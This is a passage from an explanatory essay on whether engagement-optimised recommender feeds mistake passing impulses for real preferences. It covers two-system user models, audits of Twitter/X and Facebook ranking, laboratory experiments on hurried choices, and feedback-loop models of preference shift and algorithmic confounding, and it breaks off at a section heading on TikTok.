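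The other limit is that the basic model cannot support part 3, the claim that feeds strengthen passing tendencies. Items come from a fixed mix regardless of what the user has just done, so a person who gives in to system 1 ten times in a row gets the same kind of eleventh item as anyone else. Moreishness is not addiction here, because today's session has no effect on what the user will want tomorrow. The model also leaves out passing moods and assumes a constant chance of an automatic response. It shows that engagement is ambiguous, but showing that a feed strengthens the impulse would require a feedback loop. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates a recommender that does adapt to such a user, though only with synthetic data.

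Some other simplifications matter less. In the basic model, the user's interest ends suddenly, but Kleinberg and colleagues also analysed a version where each item is worth slightly less than the one before. The user behaves much the same way, except that engagement rises in stretches separated by sudden drops, which happen when the user becomes unwilling to start the last few items.

### Choosing from several items

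A feed that plays one video after another lets the user only continue or stop, while YouTube with autoplay off shows a set of thumbnails to choose from. Offering more options can give system 2 less control, as Kleinberg and colleagues show in an extension of their model. The user scans the options and immediately picks any that appeals to system 1. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of appealing to system 1, a set of five has a 67% chance of including at least one that does. Adding options improves the best one available but makes system 2 less likely to do the choosing. The number of options that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, but it can also be lower, because users who fear getting drawn in become pickier about staying.

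What people choose can be as misleading as how long they stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every item two scores, enrichment for its real worth to the user and temptation for its immediate appeal. The user picks whichever option has the highest weighted average of the two. Suppose that someone puts a weight of 0.4 on enrichment and 0.6 on temptation, and has these options (the numbers are invented):

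| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip video | 3 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Short documentary | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Scrolling another app | 1 | 7 | 4.6 |
| Four-hour epic | 11 | 0 | 4.4 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user watches it and gets an enrichment of 10. If it also recommends the gossip video, the user picks that instead and gets 3. A platform that learns from clicks will then treat that choice as a preference for gossip.

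Recommending whatever is most enriching also fails, because a user offered only the epic goes to the other app and gets 1. Anwar and colleagues report that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. They conclude that a good recommender needs some temptation to compete with the alternatives, and should take those alternatives into account. It may be best to recommend nothing to a student who ought to be revising for an exam. Their method needs ratings as well as clicks, and assumes that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose it. It also suits films and long videos better than posts on X or Facebook, which people consume almost as soon as they see them.

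### A failure without impulses

A platform that relies on engagement can misjudge what users value even when they never act on impulse. In a separate model of recommendation, most users prefer popular content, a minority prefer niche content, and the platform doesn't know at first which kind each user is. Optimising for engagement can still greatly reduce users' utility, partly because a click shows only that an item was better than the alternative, not how much better. Suppose a niche user values a popular video at 1.1, a niche video at 3 and doing something else at 1. A platform that shows this user only popular videos will get a click every time, but the user will get 1.9 less value from each video than from a niche one.

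The remedy in that model is to start with a mix of popular and niche items and learn from what each user picks. If the platform puts enough weight on the future, this brings both utility and engagement close to their maximum, even though the platform never measures utility. Part of the problem is therefore poor use of engagement data, which a better experiment can sometimes fix. But the remedy works because users in the model pick what they value, and if they were tempted, the same experiment would partly measure temptation.

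### Whether users can correct the platform

Someone who knows that the platform learns from behaviour might refuse tempting items on purpose, to train it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the earlier model, in which the user is passive, to cover this. In the extended model, system 2 decides whether to accept each recommendation, and system 1 decides how long the user then stays. The platform updates its estimate of the user's type after every response.

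One of his examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose that accepting one of the singer's songs keeps this person listening for ten tracks, while accepting a calm one keeps them listening for four. If the listener always accepts both, the platform gains more by playing the singer. Calm music becomes the better choice for the platform only if the listener accepts the singer less than 40% of the time. Each time they refuse, they miss some music they would have enjoyed a little, and they benefit only later.

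Shirali proves that resisting recommendations is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Those with a shorter horizon go along with the recommendations, and the platform in effect trains them. The necessary horizon can be long, and it depends partly on other users, because a listener whose tastes differ from the majority's has to work harder to stand out. Looking that far ahead is hard for someone who struggles with impulsiveness, even though in the model the reflective side makes every decision to accept or refuse.

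If users can signal that they don't want an item with a little effort, such as an extra click, they no longer have to leave in order to object, so they don't need to plan nearly as far ahead. X's "not interested" button is roughly this kind of signal. Shirali also assumes a very capable platform that has already worked out how each type of user behaves, so real users may find it harder to convey their preferences.

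### What retention can reveal

Companies can reasonably reply that they track whether people come back as well as minutes within a session, and that users who feel an app wastes their time should eventually stop opening it. Some recommenders do target return visits. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a method at Pinterest that favours posts users are likely to save and look at again. In a test on 24 million people, the method raised the number of active users by 0.1%. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an audio service that predicts how many days out of the next 60 a listener will return to a podcast or playlist, but adds that recommenders are often optimised for short-term measures.

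In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, return visits do carry information, because system 2 decides whether to open the app. They suggest looking at people whose outside options differ. For example, three equally large groups of users might all see the starting feed, with v = 1.4 and q = 0.8, but have outside options worth 0.8, 1 and 1.2.

| Moreishness p | Groups that still use the app | Session length for those who remain | Average over all three groups |
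|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All three | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | W = 0.8 and W = 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | W = 0.8 only | 8 | 2.7 |

A company that looks only at its remaining users sees sessions grow from 5 items to 8, but it can detect the problem by tracking total use. Total use is not an unusual target. According to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), aggregate engagement is the central business metric at a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users.

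However, total use can rise while utility falls. In this example, total use peaks at a p of about 0.45, just before the group with the best alternatives would leave. Compared with p = 0, that group's utility falls from 1 to 0. Utility also falls in the other two groups, from 2 to about 1.2 and from 3 to about 2.3, but retention figures don't show this because these users keep using the app. The risk of losing people with good alternatives protects everyone else by restraining the platform, but only from going past the point where those people would quit.

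The model also assumes that people deciding whether to return correctly estimate what the app is worth to them. Someone with W = 1 who believes that p is 0.5 when it is 0.75 expects a utility of 1 and gets −1. If they never notice, they will keep coming back even though the app makes them worse off.

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, add a problem of timing. In the original model a user either comes or doesn't, so the platform may find out that its feed has become too moreish only when the user has gone. The researchers, who worked at Meta, replaced this with a rate of return that rises and falls:

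rate of return = base rate + the sum, over past sessions, of (a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here s is the time since a session, a₁ depends on how moreish that session was, and a₂ on how useful it was. Both effects fade, but the pull of a moreish session fades faster because β₁ is larger than β₂. In the simulations, β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1, so after one unit of time the impulsive pull drops to about 2% of its initial strength and the useful one to 37%. A person who reopens the app within minutes could be acting on either, but one who returns well after the impulse has faded probably found something worthwhile.

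Agarwal and colleagues prove that a platform with enough data can use the timing of visits to separate impulse from preference. This is an important exception to the ambiguity of engagement data, because the method relies on behaviour alone. One condition of the proof is that what a user sees in a session does not depend on when they visited before, but an actual feed uses past visits to choose what comes next. The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data generated from their own model.

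They also leave out long-term addiction, which is probably the most serious gap. The method identifies an impulse by how quickly its effect fades, but the habit effects in the *Digital Addiction* experiment lasted for weeks. If someone opens an app every morning out of a habit they would like to break, the method would count those visits as evidence that the app is useful to them.

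## Whether feeds favour what people react to over what they say they want

The models in the previous section show that engagement can mislead a platform about what its users want. Finding out whether this happens on the large platforms requires audits of real feeds. Counting the angry posts in a feed isn't enough, because someone who follows many angry commentators will see a lot of anger however the posts are ordered. Comparing the feed with a chronological feed from the same accounts is more informative, because the chronological feed reflects the user's own choice of whom to follow. But users might prefer the angrier posts from those accounts and have no setting to request them, so researchers also need to ask users about individual posts.

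In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023, a few months before it became X. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then went through all of these tweets, about twenty each, in random order.

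For each tweet, participants recorded how the author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered the tweet political, they also recorded its leaning, whether the author expressed hostility towards the other side, and how it changed their view of each side. People could take part up to four times, and the 806 participants did so 1,730 times in total.

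### What ranking added to the feed

The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one. Differences are in standard deviations of the chronological feed, so a value of 1 would equal the typical spread within that feed.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the other side | not asked | +0.24 |
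| Reader's view of the opposing side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | not asked | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

An earlier version of the paper, which Milli and colleagues wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that 62% of the political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. For hostility towards the other side, the figures were 46% and 38%. Someone reading ten political tweets would therefore see about one more angry tweet in the ranked feed, which is a noticeable difference, though just over half of the political tweets in the chronological feed were also angry.

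The researchers expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, because companies test whether their algorithms keep people coming back, and pleasant feelings should help with that. But readers felt more of every emotion the survey asked about, including happiness, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations.

The last row of the table doesn't fully support either side of the argument. Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, which contradicts the claim that engagement ranking gives people a worse feed than no ranking at all. But they liked its political tweets less than those they would have seen without ranking. The other tweets must have made up for this, either because the algorithm chose better ones or because it changed the mix of topics.

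Users rated the ranked feed only 0.06 standard deviations better than the chronological feed overall, a small gain for a personalised system given that a chronological feed doesn't select tweets for quality. They rated its political tweets worse. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so by the company's usual measure it was a clear success.

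### What users would have picked instead

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent, and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed, with ties broken at random. This feed was bound to do well on stated preference, but it also contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisan and hostile material than the ranked feed. Users therefore did not want at least some of the extra anger on Twitter.

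However, the new feed also contained more of what its readers already agreed with. It was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side, and less hostile mainly because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common as before. Twitter's algorithm, by contrast, had raised the other side's share of political tweets from 11% in the chronological feed to 16%, while the share from the reader's own side rose only from 48% to 50%.

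People who approve of attacks on their opponents when asked about each one probably have a stable taste for such attacks, even if not an admirable one, rather than just a momentary temper. Their answers also make it less likely that participants were just trying to look good, since someone who wanted to seem fair-minded would presumably have objected to insults aimed at either side.

A platform might be able to rank by what users say they want without showing them more like-minded content. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between tweets a user rated equally by favouring the less hostile one, rather than at random, hostile content fell sharply and exposure to the user's own side did not increase. The pool was also only twenty tweets, and Twitter's algorithm had chosen about half of them. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had included more of them.

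The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users. Participants also judged the emotions in the tweets, and their politics may have affected their judgements, though the results were qualitatively similar when the language model GPT-4 labelled the text.

A larger problem is that the algorithm also influences the chronological feed. People often follow accounts they discover through the ranked feed, and authors learn to write what gets a response. If this has made ordinary tweets angrier, the audit understates the total effect of ranking.

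### The weight of a few replies

Asking people about every tweet shows what they want to see, but not which of their actions caused the algorithm to show them something else. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, investigated this by comparing feeds with people's personal values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the researchers recruited 715 active American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed, which X's algorithm fills, and their "Following" feed, which comes from accounts they chose.

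The participants also completed a survey based on a standard psychological theory that distinguishes 19 values, such as tolerance, humility and hedonism. The researchers scored posts on the same values to check whether the posts X amplified matched what each participant cared about. This scoring involves some judgement, because readers can disagree about which values a joke or a news story expresses. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues treat such expression as partly subjective in *Whose Values?*, a separate paper on measuring values in posts.

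Posts from followed accounts generally reflected users' values. But the values that the algorithm amplified correlated negatively with users' own, so it was more likely to promote posts that clashed with what a user cared about. In an article reprinted by Stuff, three of the researchers explain that X tended to amplify posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and to demote posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

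Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's announcement of the study, attributes this to people engaging more with content they disagree with. The researchers give a narrower explanation, which centres on replies. People mostly respond by liking posts, and they engage with plenty of material that fits their values, but they often write replies to object. Although replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, the researchers conclude that X's algorithm learns far more from a reply than from a like.

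Only about 7 in 100 interactions are replies, but they could still matter a lot if they are weighted heavily. If the other 93 all count as likes, replies contribute more than everything else combined once a reply weighs about 14 times as much as a like. At 27 to 1, the lower of the two ratios reported for Twitter's 2023 code, replies would supply about two-thirds of the weighted total. At 10 to 1, the ratio in X's August 2026 code, they would supply about 42%. X had not published the weights it was using in autumn 2024, so this rough calculation shows only that the explanation is plausible.

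The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers think this is because Democrats object more to the posts they reply to. But Epstein told 404 Media that X might also have more right-wing content, and that he would need more research to know.

### Why a snapshot cannot show a loop

Epstein and colleagues write that engagement-maximising algorithms exploit angry replies to create "runaway feedback loops of increasing value misalignment". Such a loop would produce the pattern they found. But the study was observational, and it compared feeds with people's values but did not track how a person's feed changed after they replied to something.

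Other processes could produce the same pattern. X may amplify posts about tradition and public order for everybody, perhaps because they are popular or because people on all sides reply to them. Democrats tend to place less weight on those values, so they would see a larger mismatch even if their own replies had no effect on their feeds. People may also reply to posts that clash with their values because their feeds already contain so many. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) accordingly reports the researchers' view that replies "may" drive the effect.

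Even if this feedback loop exists, it may level off before posts that clash with a user's values fill the feed. Suppose 20% of the feed would clash with their values if they never replied to anything, and arguing with those posts adds half of the previous week's share to that 20%. The share then rises from 20% to 30%, 35% and 37.5%, and levels off at 40%. In this example, clashing posts would fill the feed only if arguing added at least four-fifths of the previous week's share. Someone who looks at the feed once and finds 40% cannot tell whether the share is growing, has levelled off or was always 40%. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for weeks, and preferably assign some of them at random to reply more or less often.

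X's staff can study this better because they can track accounts over time and test changes to the algorithm. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study in August 2026. According to 404 Media, he wrote that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a response, and that the company had known angry replies led people to see more ragebait. His account is stronger evidence for the loop than the correlation is, and a company has little reason to invent such an admission, although Bier was presenting the problem as one X had fixed.

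The fix, which he dated to the previous month, was to multiply the reply predictor's weight by 15 for friends' posts. Suppose a stranger's infuriating post has a 10% predicted chance of a reply and a friend's post has a 2% chance. With a reply weight of 5, this adds 0.5 points to the stranger's post and 0.1 to the friend's. After the boost, the friend's post gets 1.5 points instead. The stranger's post keeps the same score, but many more posts now outrank it.

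Bier said that this reduced ragebait roughly tenfold. He did not define ragebait in that statement or explain how X counted it, so the size of the reduction is hard to assess. The boost also seems smaller in later code. In the version from after 24 November, a reply between mutual followers has a weight of 20, four times the August figure for replies. X may have lowered the boost since July, or may apply part of it elsewhere. A large reduction is still plausible, and would make the 2024 feeds a poor guide to what X shows people now.

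The change also bears on part 2 of the claim, that a system trained on engagement cannot distinguish impulses from preferences. As Bier describes it, X used the relationship between two users to infer what a reply probably meant, rather than asking people whether they had enjoyed an argument. The inference will sometimes be wrong, because friends also make each other angry, but the change suggests that a platform can make better use of engagement data without knowing anyone's state of mind.

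### Algorithms trained on hurried choices

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested in the laboratory whether an algorithm favours people's own group more when it learns from their quick decisions. They controlled the circumstances in which people chose what to engage with, which neither audit did.

Their model is similar in spirit to the two-system model in the previous section. A person values an item at u, and the chance that they click on it is:

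P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − bg)))

Here g is 1 for an item from another group and 0 for one from the person's own group. The bias b is larger for quick choices than for slow ones. For example, an item with u = 2 has an 88% chance of a click if it comes from the person's own group. If it comes from another group, the chance falls to 82% for a slow choice with b = 0.25 and 73% for a quick one with b = 0.5. The person values these items equally, but an algorithm that uses only clicks will rank them differently. The bias reverses for items with a negative u, so the formula works better as an illustration than as a description of feeds where most posts get no response.

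In the experiments, people picked four films from a list of recommendations by strangers, and could then watch one of the four. The researchers randomly gave the recommenders names that signalled their race and gender. People in the rushed condition had five minutes to choose, a warning that this was not much time, and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while the others had fifteen minutes and a clock that counted in minutes. The researchers then trained separate algorithms on the rushed and unrushed choices, and tested both on the same group of people, whose choices they had not used for training.

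| | Own-group advantage in people's choices | Own-group advantage in the algorithm's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, unrushed | 1.4 percentage points | about 1 place |
| Experiment 1, rushed | 3.1 percentage points | 2.7 places |
| Experiment 2, unrushed | 0.8 percentage points (not significant) | 1.9 places |
| Experiment 2, rushed | 0.5 percentage points (not significant) | 3.3 places |

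The first experiment, with 981 people, fits the theory well. Rushing more than doubled the favouritism in people's choices, and the algorithm trained on rushed choices was also more biased. The second experiment, with 753 white men, is much less clear. Rushed participants showed slightly less favouritism than unrushed ones, and neither result was distinguishable from zero. However, the algorithm trained on rushed choices was still more biased than the one trained on unrushed choices.

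Agan and colleagues argue that an algorithm can reveal a bias too small to detect in individual choices, because it averages over many of them. It can also magnify a bias by ranking items according to how likely people are to choose them. Suppose people choose 20% of films recommended by their own group and 17% of otherwise identical films recommended by others. An algorithm that learns these rates will rank every film recommended by their own group above all the others, although people's own choices differ only slightly. Ranking can enlarge a small tendency in this way, but in the second experiment the algorithm may also have picked up chance patterns in its training data, particularly as rushing did not increase the bias in people's own choices. In July 2025, Agan and colleagues registered further online experiments on the idea.

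### From the laboratory to Facebook

The same project includes the comparison of Facebook's News Feed and "People You May Know" described earlier. That comparison assumes that people think more about friend suggestions than about posts, and a survey of 300 people supported this. Respondents reported thinking more about friend suggestions by 0.22 standard deviations on an index of nine measures, including carefulness and mental effort. That difference is fairly small for an explanation to rest on.

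For the American audit, interviewers watched 662 users' screens over Zoom and recorded the first 60 posts in each feed. Users rated each post by a person from 1 (could skip it) to 7 (definitely wanted to see it). Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed placed those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. The researchers also examined friend suggestions for 436 users, where they found no such advantage and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places.

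Among 200 users in India, the News Feed advantage was 1.11 places, measured by religion instead of race. The friend suggestions there showed no detectable bias either, but the sample was too small to rule out an advantage of up to 0.84 places.

A difference of a little over one place in a list of 60 is small. The researchers also recorded the recent activity of 104 American users, and the differences there were more striking. Friends of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts the user most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts Facebook displayed, and 59.9% of the last ten posts the user had reacted to or commented on. The feed thus fell between what people said they wanted and what they reacted to, as one would expect of a system that learns from behaviour. However, the feed itself could explain some of the gap between 50.5% and 59.9%, because people can react only to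 posts they see.

The two features differ in other ways besides haste, and the researchers measured them differently, asking users how much they wanted to see each post but how familiar they were with each suggested friend. News Feed has also favoured posts by people close to the user, and many people have closer ties within their own group. The advantage remained when the researchers excluded family members, but closeness among friends is harder to exclude. Users might also have hidden a preference for their own group, although none of the 50 people asked about the study's purpose mentioned race.

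### When the slower reaction is the misleading one

Agan and colleagues suggest that platforms could reduce the bias by comparing actions that need different amounts of thought. If people linger on one kind of post but rarely choose to share it, the lingering may be automatic, and the algorithm could give it less weight. Like the timing of return visits, this would be a partial exception to part 2, because it could work with behavioural data alone.

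In the findings from X, replies were the responses that clashed with people's values, even though writing a reply generally takes more thought than pressing "like". A platform that gave more weight to slower actions might therefore favour replies and fill the feed with arguments. The effort behind an action shows how much someone cared about responding, but not whether they wanted to see the post. To correct for bias, a platform would have to check its slower signals against what users say they want.

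The studies' findings also differ on which posts engagement ranking favours. On Facebook it favoured the user's own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference would have reduced that advantage. On Twitter it showed users more posts from their political opponents, and ranking by stated preference would have removed them. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately, whereas racial favouritism is more often automatic.

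The type of engagement may also matter. Facebook's audit covered posts by friends, which people often like out of affection, while Twitter's ranked feed could include posts by strangers that people answer in anger. Both results are compatible with an algorithm that promotes whatever gets a response. They are much harder to reconcile with the idea that feeds always separate people from those who differ from them, or always confront people with their enemies.

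### Whether any of these states was transient

Part 1 of the claim is that what people do in the moment often differs from what they would prefer on reflection. The evidence is fairly good for political posts on Twitter, where more engagement came with lower ratings, and suggestive for race and religion on Facebook. But a rating given seconds after reading a tweet is an imperfect measure of a considered preference. Someone the tweet has just angered may reject it in irritation or want more of the fight, and could answer differently the next morning. A post's clash with someone's values is even weaker evidence of what they would prefer, since a person who cares about the climate may welcome the chance to argue with those who don't.

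On part 2, the audits show that ranked feeds wrongly treated some reactions as preferences, but not that engagement data make this unavoidable. If a platform gives too much weight to replies, its engineers can reduce the problem, as X says it did, but no set of weights would remove the ambiguity in the earlier models.

None of the audits tracked users' moods over time. Milli and colleagues asked how each tweet made people feel, but not how they had felt beforehand or how long the feeling lasted, so they measured anger as an effect of the feed and not as an existing state that the feed responded to. Epstein and colleagues measured values, which are among a person's more stable characteristics. The anger behind a reply may have been transient, but they inferred users' objections from the content of posts and did not record users' moods.

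The laboratory experiments come closest to the definition of a transient bias. Time pressure is temporary, and in the first experiment people under it chose differently from people with time to think. But it brought out a group prejudice that probably lasts much longer than five minutes. The algorithm trained on the hurried choices then carried their effect into its rankings for other people, whose choices were not used to train it.

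## How a passing state can shape later recommendations

The audits described so far looked at feeds at one point in time, so they could not test part 3 of the claim, that feeds repeat and enlarge a passing tendency. The strongest version of part 3 is that the feed stays changed after the user's state has passed. Whether that happens depends on how the system learns, as a small example shows.

### A toy example

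The numbers in this example are invented. A feed shows a user 100 videos a day, 10 of them about heartbreak. The user normally engages with 10% of videos on any topic. For three days, a low mood raises this to 30% for heartbreak videos and leaves it at 10% for everything else. By the fourth day the mood has gone.

Suppose the system only counts engagements, and a topic's share of one day's engagements becomes its share of the next day's feed. On the first day, the user engages with 3 heartbreak videos and 9 others, so heartbreak gets 3/12, or 25%, of the next day's feed. On the second day, the user engages with 7.5 of the 25 heartbreak videos and 7.5 of the 75 others, so the share rises to 50%. On the third day, the user engages with 15 heartbreak videos and 5 others, and the share rises to 75%. On the fourth day, the user is back to engaging with 10% of everything, or 7.5 heartbreak videos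 and 2.5 others. Heartbreak's share therefore stays at 75% from then on, even though the user is no more interested in it than before the mood.

Now suppose the system corrects for exposure by dividing the engagements with each topic by the number of times it showed that topic. During the mood, the rate for heartbreak is three times the rate for other videos, so the system triples the topic's usual weight from 10 to 30, while the weight of all other videos stays at 90. Heartbreak then makes up 25% of the feed. The share stays at 25% the next day because the ratio between the two rates doesn't depend on what the feed contained. When the rates are equal again, the share returns to 10%.

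| Day | Mood | Heartbreak share with raw counts | Heartbreak share with exposure correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | Low | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | Low | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | Normal | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | Normal | 75% | 10% |

Raw counts fail here because they mix up what the user likes with what the feed contained. Returning to normal is not enough to bring heartbreak's share of the feed back down, because the user would have to engage with it less than with other topics. If they were a third as likely to engage with it, its share would fall back to 10% in three days.

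Exposure correction prevents the rise in the videos' share from compounding or outlasting the mood, but it does not help the system distinguish an impulse from a preference. The share still rises to 25% during the mood, whether or not the user wants those videos.

### What decides whether the feed recovers

Platforms build their ranking scores from the predicted chance that a user will respond to a post if they see it. That is a rate, so actual feeds should behave more like the corrected system than the one that uses raw counts. But counts can still affect what the feed shows. If a retrieval model looks for videos similar to the last hundred a user engaged with, and the feed has mostly offered videos about heartbreak, it will mostly find more of them. Feeds also sort posts by score instead of giving each topic a proportional share, so even a well-corrected system could fill the top of the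 feed with heartbreak while the mood lasts.

Discarding old data does not always stop a passing mood from shaping the feed. The raw-count system uses only the latest day's data and still gets stuck, because the feed's contents still reflect the mood. With exposure correction, the length of the memory matters more. If the system uses only the latest day, heartbreak's share of the feed jumps to 25% and recovers at once. If it averages over the past 30 days, 27 of them normal, the share never exceeds about 12%, but it stays near that level for almost four weeks after the mood has passed. Designers therefore have to trade off the size of the feed's reaction against how long it lasts.

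Exploration, which means showing some videos regardless of what the user has engaged with, also helps. Suppose the raw-count system fills a fifth of the feed from the original mix, in which heartbreak makes up 10%. Heartbreak then peaks at 54% of the feed instead of 75%, and ten days later it is down to about 15%. The drawback is that a fifth of the feed is not tailored to the user's tastes.

A platform can also keep separate short-term and long-term profiles. If half of the feed follows the current session and half follows the slowly changing long-term profile, the mood raises heartbreak's share of the feed to about 17.5%, and the effect soon fades. This works only if the mood is rare, because one that returns every night for months will become part of the long-term profile too.

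None of these measures solves the problem of recurring moods. A model that uses the time of day as an input could learn that a user engages with content about heartbreak at midnight, and show it only then. The prediction would be accurate, and the recommendations would not outlast the mood. But the system would still cater to the impulse each time it returned, which is a large part of what critics object to.

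### Models in which the user changes too

In the toy example, the user's tastes never change. Several theorists have studied what happens if each recommendation also changes those tastes slightly (a preference shift). *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user who has a level of interest μ in each item and clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). In the paper's simulations, a click moves the interest by a small fixed amount, and ignoring the item moves it by the same amount in the opposite direction.

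Suppose a click adds 0.01, the largest step they used. Someone who starts at μ = 1 clicks 73% of the time, so their interest rises more often than it falls. After about 160 showings, it will typically have reached 2, where they click 88% of the time. Their interest then rises faster because they click more often.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they drift without limit from where they started. In the weak form, interests may return between ever larger excursions, while in the strong form they move away permanently. They prove that both forms occur under fairly mild conditions if the system keeps showing an item forever. The strong form requires that a large interest tends to keep growing, whereas a passing mood fades. The theorem on strong degeneracy therefore does not apply to a transient bias unless repeated exposure makes it last.

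The researchers also found that a system that predicts the user's interests perfectly, and always shows the items of highest interest, produces degeneracy faster than one that makes mistakes. Exploration usually slows the process, but it can also speed it up by uncovering the items that reinforce themselves most. Even random recommendations eventually lead to degeneracy. The most reliable remedy in the model is a steady supply of new items, so that the system never has to show any one of them indefinitely. TikTok and YouTube have a constant supply of new videos, but an "item" in the model can also be a whole category, and showing a user new videos about heartbreak does little to move them out of that category.

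One objection to this model is that it treats items as unrelated, whereas recommenders rely on the similarities between them. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a paper by researchers at Harvard and Facebook, addressed this with a system that describes users and items by a shared set of features. It gives each item a score s and predicts that the user will like it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The user then reacts more strongly than predicted:

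actual chance − predicted chance = γ × α × r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

Here γ measures how easily the user is influenced, and α keeps the result between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the actual chance is 79%. The system raises its score to correct the error, the user's liking rises again, and the new prediction is also too low. For items with negative scores, the predictions are too high, and each correction lowers the user's liking further.

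Such a loop could settle only at a fixed point, where the system has no more errors to correct. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, the only fixed point is a user with a score of zero for every item. They also prove that this point is unstable, so any slight initial preference grows. But this does not mean that it grows quickly or at a constant pace. At a score of 2, the gap between the actual and predicted chance is only about half a percentage point.

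In one simulation, a user with some initial liking for problematic items saw a growing share of them, even when they made up as little as 0.1% of the catalogue. Similar but milder items led the user to them. The feed stayed more varied when the researchers made the system update its profile of the user more slowly.

The theory's weak point is how it describes the user. Its equation defines what people like in terms of the system's current estimate, so they have no settled taste to return to. Amplification follows almost directly from that assumption, which is reasonable for someone acquiring a taste but poor for someone whose anger passes within two days.

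### Models in which only the data are skewed

A feedback loop can do damage even if nobody's tastes change. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) studies algorithmic confounding, which occurs when a system trains on behaviour that its own earlier recommendations influenced, without accounting for that influence. This is the problem that makes raw counts misleading in the toy example.

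One simulation compared several kinds of recommender on communities of 100 users with fixed preferences. When a system trained only once, users' choices became slightly too similar and then recovered. When it retrained at every step, their choices grew more alike than they would have been under ideal recommendations, with no benefit to the users. The worst-served users tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to correct for exposure made users better off and their choices less alike, which fits the toy example.

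Chaney and colleagues explicitly leave out mood, assuming that an item's value to a user stays roughly constant. They argue that fluctuations are probably small and matter least for important choices. This assumption seems reasonable for choosing a film, but less so for a feed in which people make hundreds of unimportant choices an hour. The simulations show that retraining can entrench an error, but not that moods are a major source of such errors.

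More recent work suggests that short studies can miss the effect. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated regular retraining of recommenders on records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening. People who followed recommendations more often appeared to consume a wider variety of things by the end. But when the researchers held that frequency constant and tracked each person over time, the variety of what they consumed declined with every recommender tested.

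A passing reaction can also spread to other people's feeds. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models a platform that ranks news items by popularity, where a click counts 1 and a like or share counts an extra η. Suppose a moderate article has 100 clicks and 5 shares, and an extreme one has 80 clicks and 30 shares (invented numbers). The extreme article ranks higher whenever η is above 0.8. Being at the top then brings it more clicks, which keep it there.

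Germano and colleagues assume that people with extreme views are more likely to share, so a higher η raises engagement but also increases misinformation and polarisation. The users in their model act on settled beliefs rather than moods, but the ranking would work the same way if people shared an article while angry, and the article could stay near the top after they had calmed down.

### How quickly TikTok picks up an interest

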